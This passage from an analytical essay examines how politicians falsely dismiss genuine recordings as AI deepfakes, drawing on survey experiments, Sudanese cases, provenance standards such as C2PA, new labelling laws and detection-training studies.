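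Party loyalty can also lead people to doubt real videos. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Many supporters already want a reason to dismiss such a video, which helps explain why oppositional rallying might succeed against video where informational uncertainty fails.

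Other evidence suggests that a genuine video remains largely persuasive even when someone calls it fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, mainly studied deepfakes, but they also warned some participants that an unedited video was a deepfake. In an American experiment, an actor playing a local official admitted to taking a bribe. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), participants given no warning rated him at 2.18 on average, and those given the false warning rated him at 1.29. In a later British experiment, an actor played a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. The false warning did not significantly change whether participants thought she had eaten meat or whether they thought the video was fake.

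The warning seemed to come from a neutral source, so a politician's own denial should carry less weight. On the other hand, the official and the influencer were fictional and had no loyal supporters. Each of these conditions also had only 38 to 60 people. Still, the false warning left most of the damage in place, which is evidence against the idea that the word "deepfake" makes video evidence worthless.

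### A real denial in Sudan

Studies of real denials are rare. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines one by the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol. In July 2023, Ardol said on Twitter that AI had produced a leaked recording in which he and two other men expressed contentious views about the 2018 revolution and leading politicians. He added that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. Investigations found that the recording was authentic.

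The lie seems to have failed. Mohamed coded 105 of the most-liked replies and classed 96 (91.4 percent) as distrusting Ardol's statement and two (1.9 percent) as trusting it. Many repliers argued that AI could not have made the recording because it had overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes. Others told Ardol to stand by his words or said they had never trusted him.

The most-liked replies to a politician's post are not a representative sample of the people who reply, let alone of the public. Anyone who accepted Ardol's excuse without replying would not be counted. Mohamed's category also covers distrust of the whole message, including its author, so some of these people may have rejected Ardol without forming a view on the audio. Of the replies to a post containing an actual AI fake, a cloned recording of Sudan's army chief, 82.1 percent expressed distrust. That is nearly as high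 as the share for Ardol's false denial, which suggests that distrust in replies is a poor measure of how well people can detect AI. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell whether Ardol would have done better by staying silent.

The repliers' best argument is also weaker now. In 2023 it was reasonable to think that AI could not imitate three men talking over one another in local slang. A politician who told the same lie today would face fewer objections of that kind.

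Another Sudanese case went differently. Early in the civil war, supporters of the army spread claims that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that the evidence of his survival was fake, some of it AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports. Of the 378 people in it who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing he was dead, only 52.6 percent believed the video was real. The rest distrusted it or were unsure. Many of them had reason to want him dead, while Ardol's critics did not want to believe him. The contrast fits the view that people accept a claim of fakery when it suits them, though rumours about a twin and a body double also circulated, so AI doesn't explain all of the doubt.

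### Gaps in the experiments

Participants in each of these experiments saw at most one false claim per scandal, but politicians can repeat the excuse for years. Repetition might make the excuse more believable by making it familiar, or it might make it less effective. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that the lie might start to reduce support after a certain point, but no participant in their study heard it twice.

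The experiments also gave opponents and reporters little chance to respond. Schiff and colleagues tested a response once, in April 2021, when some participants read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. The gain in support disappeared, but even without the fact-check it was only 0.08 standard deviations and borderline statistically significant, so there was little for the fact-check to remove. These participants also saw the correction immediately after the lie, whereas in a campaign it may arrive days later.

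Saying "I would vote for the politician" in a survey is also very different from voting. In the American studies, the researchers chose four politicians who had left office, to avoid influencing real elections, and the scandals involved offensive remarks rather than crimes. Participants were more willing to express support than to say they would donate. By election day, real voters may have forgotten both the scandal and the denial.

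The most important gap in the evidence for Goldstein and Lohn's forecast may be audio. All the experiments on politicians' denials used text or video with sound, yet many disputed recordings in real politics, including Ardol's, are audio alone. A voice recording gives listeners no face, room or crowd to check, so the liar's dividend could be larger for audio than for video, but an experiment would have to test this.

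## Have the proposed remedies been adopted, and do they help?

Since January 2024, companies and legislators have focused mostly on provenance, meaning records of where media came from. These records help least with the leaked recordings that politicians most want to deny. Researchers have made some progress on helping people tell real media from fake. A norm against false denials would address the lie most directly, but it hardly exists.

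### A norm against false denials

A norm works by making candidates lose more when they are exposed. The candidate in the earlier invented example began to lie once her chance of being believed reached 60 percent. She would go back to apologising only if exposure lost her more than 7.6 points of support instead of six. Reporters, donors and party colleagues could make up the difference by treating a false claim of "deepfake" as a scandal in itself.

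No party or campaign association appears to have promised not to call genuine material fake, and no code of conduct appears to include such a promise. Existing proposals concern making fakes. The Harris School of Public Policy's *AI and Elections Best Practices*, for example, urges parties, politicians and campaigns to pledge publicly not to use deceptive AI-generated content. A candidate could keep that pledge and still dismiss genuine recordings of himself as AI-generated.

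The best-known agreement also leaves politicians free to dismiss real content as fake. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. According to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, it committed them to labelling and limiting such content rather than banning it. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, calls on the platforms to renew their 2024 commitments. Renewal would help voters spot fakes but would not prevent false denials.

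American legislators can't easily ban politicians from dismissing real videos as fake. In 2012 the Supreme Court sided with Xavier Alvarez, whom prosecutors had charged with falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor. As *Deepfakes & Other Falsehoods* (2020) explains, the case made clear that the First Amendment presumptively protects people who deceive others with false statements. That protection would presumably cover a politician who falsely says "that video is AI". Defamation law might still apply if the politician accuses a named journalist of forging the video, knowing that to be false, but it would not cover a vague remark like "Who can tell these days?"

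A norm against falsely denying genuine clips could also make such denials more rewarding for the few politicians who still make them. In the earlier Bayesian example, a voter who assumed that 30 percent of damaging clips were fake put the chance that a clip was fake at 58 percent after a denial. If a norm cut the share of politicians who deny genuine clips from 30 percent to 10 percent, the same voter would put it at 80 percent, because more of the remaining denials would be true. The norm therefore has to carry penalties for politicians who still lie, as well as reduce their number.

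A politician who alleges a fake could be expected to support the claim by identifying the file and letting independent examiners look at it. Victims of actual fakes, like Biden after the New Hampshire call, would lose little by agreeing, while a liar would risk a report that disproves his claim. Macron's vague accusation about the French riots would not have met this standard.

Politicians whose supporters forgive them anything would refuse to accept the standard, and nobody seems to have tested whether refusing would lose them votes. But journalists could apply it without politicians' consent, by reporting in the same sentence as a politician's claim that the politician has offered no evidence for it. The Harris School already advises journalists to work with civil society groups to check where widely shared political content comes from, and to rehearse for damaging revelations just before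 an election.

### How signed recordings work

Provenance records are meant to raise the chance that a false claim about whether media is real will be exposed. The main technical standard for these records, called content credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

When someone takes a picture with a supporting camera, the camera computes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the protected contents change. It attaches statements about the picture, such as the device and the time, and signs the package with a secret key. If someone later crops the picture in supporting software, the software adds the crop to the history and signs again. Anyone can then open the file in a validator, a program that recomputes the fingerprint and compares the signatures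 with a list of trusted certificates.

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the protected statements since signing. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that it cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or show that the scene was genuine. A forger could photograph a fake displayed on a good screen and get a valid signature for the photograph. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that an app on an ordinary phone can certify only the pixels it receives and cannot check that they came from the phone's camera. Proving that a camera captured an image therefore requires protected hardware.

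Leica sold the first consumer camera with content credentials, according to Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra's *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon's Z6 III and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone can also sign pictures. Platform support is weaker. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the credentials are optional and that screenshots and most uploads remove them, so a clip signed at capture may reach voters with no record of its history. An invisible watermark in the image can survive some of these steps and link back to the full record, so *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends using both.

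The C2PA standard also has security problems. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded that it does not yet meet its own security goals and that people should not rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. They describe how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but one of Adobe's validators kept showing the signature as valid while another company's tool showed it as invalid. On the Pixel 10 Pro, Golaszewski and colleagues could change a photograph's recorded location without invalidating its signature.

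Authenticity checks help a lying politician most when they reject a genuine file. Arizona's Secretary of State ran a pilot programme that signed official images. One image passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues trace such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A politician shown in such an image could truthfully say it had failed an authenticity check.

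Engineers can fix many of these problems. The Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard include some of the team's suggestions, but the April version addresses none of the team's remaining concerns.

### What the law requires

The legal duties now in force mostly concern AI-made content. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required clear labels and machine-readable markings on images, video and audio that AI has generated or altered. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to a European Commission announcement reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

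Maxwell (2026) reported in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that California's AI Transparency Act took effect at almost the same time. Companies that offer image, video or audio generators must embed a hidden disclosure in what their systems produce, where technically feasible, and provide a free tool for checking it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes how a further law, SB 1000, extended these duties on 30 September 2026 from systems with more than a million monthly users to nearly every generator that is publicly accessible in the state.

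Marking fakes could help defeat false denials if forgers used tools that add a mark. Suppose that 30 percent of damaging clips are fake and that 90 percent of the fakes carry a detectable mark. An unmarked clip then has only a 4 percent chance of being fake, which makes it harder for a politician to deny convincingly. But forgers have good reason to choose a generator that leaves no mark, or to remove the mark. If only 20 percent of the fakes are marked, an unmarked clip still has a 26 percent chance of being fake.

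Another California law, AB 853, comes closer to the remedy in the essay because it also covers genuine recordings. It amended the Transparency Act in 2025 by adding duties for large online platforms and manufacturers of cameras and other recording devices. The legislature gave platforms until January 2027 and device makers until January 2028, so the 2026 midterms came too early to show whether these duties help.

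### Genuine footage without a signature

Even a perfect standard would miss many of the recordings that matter most. A waiter who secretly records a candidate at a private dinner may use an old phone, send the file through an app that strips its history, or delete the history himself so that nobody can trace the recording to him. A campaign has no reason to sign a recording that would damage its candidate.

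Widespread signing could make these recordings easier to deny. Suppose that of 1,000 political clips, 900 are genuine and 100 are fake. If none are signed, a voter who picks a clip at random has a 10 percent chance of picking a fake. If cameras sign 80 percent of the genuine clips, 180 genuine clips and the same 100 fakes remain unsigned, so the chance that an unsigned clip is fake rises to 36 percent. If cameras sign 95 percent, it rises to 69 percent. The candidate at the dinner can then ask why this recording, unlike nearly every real one, has no signature.

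Hardly any leaks carry signatures, so a missing signature is little evidence of whether a leak is genuine. A careful voter would therefore compare a leak with other leaks, not with press photographs. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* similarly treats missing credentials as leaving a file's origin unresolved. Ordinary voters may not reason this way, and platforms could make them more likely to take a missing signature as a sign of fakery by putting a reassuring badge on signed videos and nothing on the others.

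The American Prospect article includes advice that campaigns invest heavily in provenance and watermark their authentic press releases. This is sensible protection against impersonators, but it would also let a dishonest candidate tell supporters to believe only what his office has signed.

Signatures also persuade only people who trust the certifier. Tech Policy Press' *In Post Authenticity AI Age Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that a certificate of authenticity is "meaningless if citizens distrust the certifier", and that many of the institutions people would need to trust are losing their standing. This is a serious problem if the certifier is a newspaper or a government office, but less so if it is a camera maker, since a voter who despises the press may have no opinion about Nikon. However, a politician who wanted to discredit a Nikon signature could point to the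 AI image that a Nikon camera signed.

### Training people to judge images

To make false denials less convincing, training has to help people recognise real material and not just catch fakes.

Early evidence on simple warnings was discouraging. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported two survey experiments in which they warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made participants more likely to think a video was fake, even when it was real, and did not make them better at spotting manipulated videos.

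More specific training can work better. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of training with no training among 1,200 Americans. Each participant then judged 15 images, ten AI-generated and five real.

| Training | Fakes recognised as fake | Real images recognised as real |
|---|---|---|
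| None | 61.3% | 84.0% |
| Written tips on common errors | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| The same tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| A game of finding the errors | 65.7% | 81.4% |
| Practice with right-or-wrong feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| An explanation of how AI makes images | 64.5% | 84.0% |

Only the two sets of tips made people better at detecting fakes by a statistically significant amount, and the version with pictures worked best, with a gain of 13 percentage points. The type of training matters because a general warning gives people a reason to suspect everything, which raises the share of clips they assume to be fake. A tip about shadows or fingers gives them something to check in a particular image, which can, at best, help them tell whether it is fake.

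Geissler and colleagues conclude that their training maintained trust in real images, but their data don't fully establish this. People who had seen the illustrated tips recognised real images four percentage points less often than untrained people. That gap could be due to chance, as the results are compatible with anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine.

Even a small drop in accuracy on real images would matter a great deal where fakes are rare. Among 1,000 images that include 50 fakes, untrained people with the scores in the table would catch about 31 fakes and wrongly reject 152 real images. People trained with the illustrated tips would catch about 37 fakes and wrongly reject 190 real images. If the four-point gap is real, trained people would wrongly reject about six more genuine images for each additional fake they caught, which would help politicians who lie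 by calling genuine images fake.

The tips can also cast doubt on real photographs. The researchers told participants to look for distorted hands and inconsistent reflections, the same "errors" that social media users claimed to see in the genuine photograph of Harris's crowd. Someone who has learned the tips can misapply them to a blurry copy of a real picture, and a politician can quote them to dismiss a real picture as fake. People using the tips probably also catch fewer fakes now, because image generators have improved since the researchers made most of their examples with DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI system.

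Two weeks later, none of the trained groups was significantly better at spotting fakes than the untrained group, so campaigns would have to repeat the training. The study also didn't test how trained voters would respond to a politician calling a real image fake.

Voters already seem suspicious enough of what they see online. Government Technology reports a YouGov survey in which Americans who were unsure about something online were six times more likely to assume it was fake than real. More than 60 percent said they came across such content at least several times a week. Training to counter the liar's dividend would have to include plenty of genuine material that looks odd, and reward people for believing it.

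### Witnesses and other cameras

People can also check whether an event happened without examining the disputed file, as they could with Harris's rally because other people had photographed it. CSET's summary of Goldstein and Lohn's essay does not mention this kind of corroboration among the remedies.

Corroboration deserves a place beside the proposed remedies because it works for unsigned footage and does not depend on a single certifier. A voter who distrusts one newspaper may accept the word of a neighbour who was there, and a liar facing footage from six unconnected people has to explain how all six faked the same event.

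The difficulty, as Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* observes, is that verification takes a lot of time and money, while dismissing something true takes almost none. The article adds that forgers can now fabricate the documents, websites and telephone voices that reporters once used as checks. It also says that such a dismissal "reliably" collects a liar's dividend, which is a stronger claim than the mixed results for video support. But it is right about delay, since a correction that takes three weeks is of little use if the recording appears ten days before the vote.

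Recordings of private events, such as a dinner, are harder to verify than recordings of rallies. Reporters can still ask other guests what the candidate said, check whether he was in town that evening, and compare the recording with details that only someone in the room would have known. This work requires time and local contacts.
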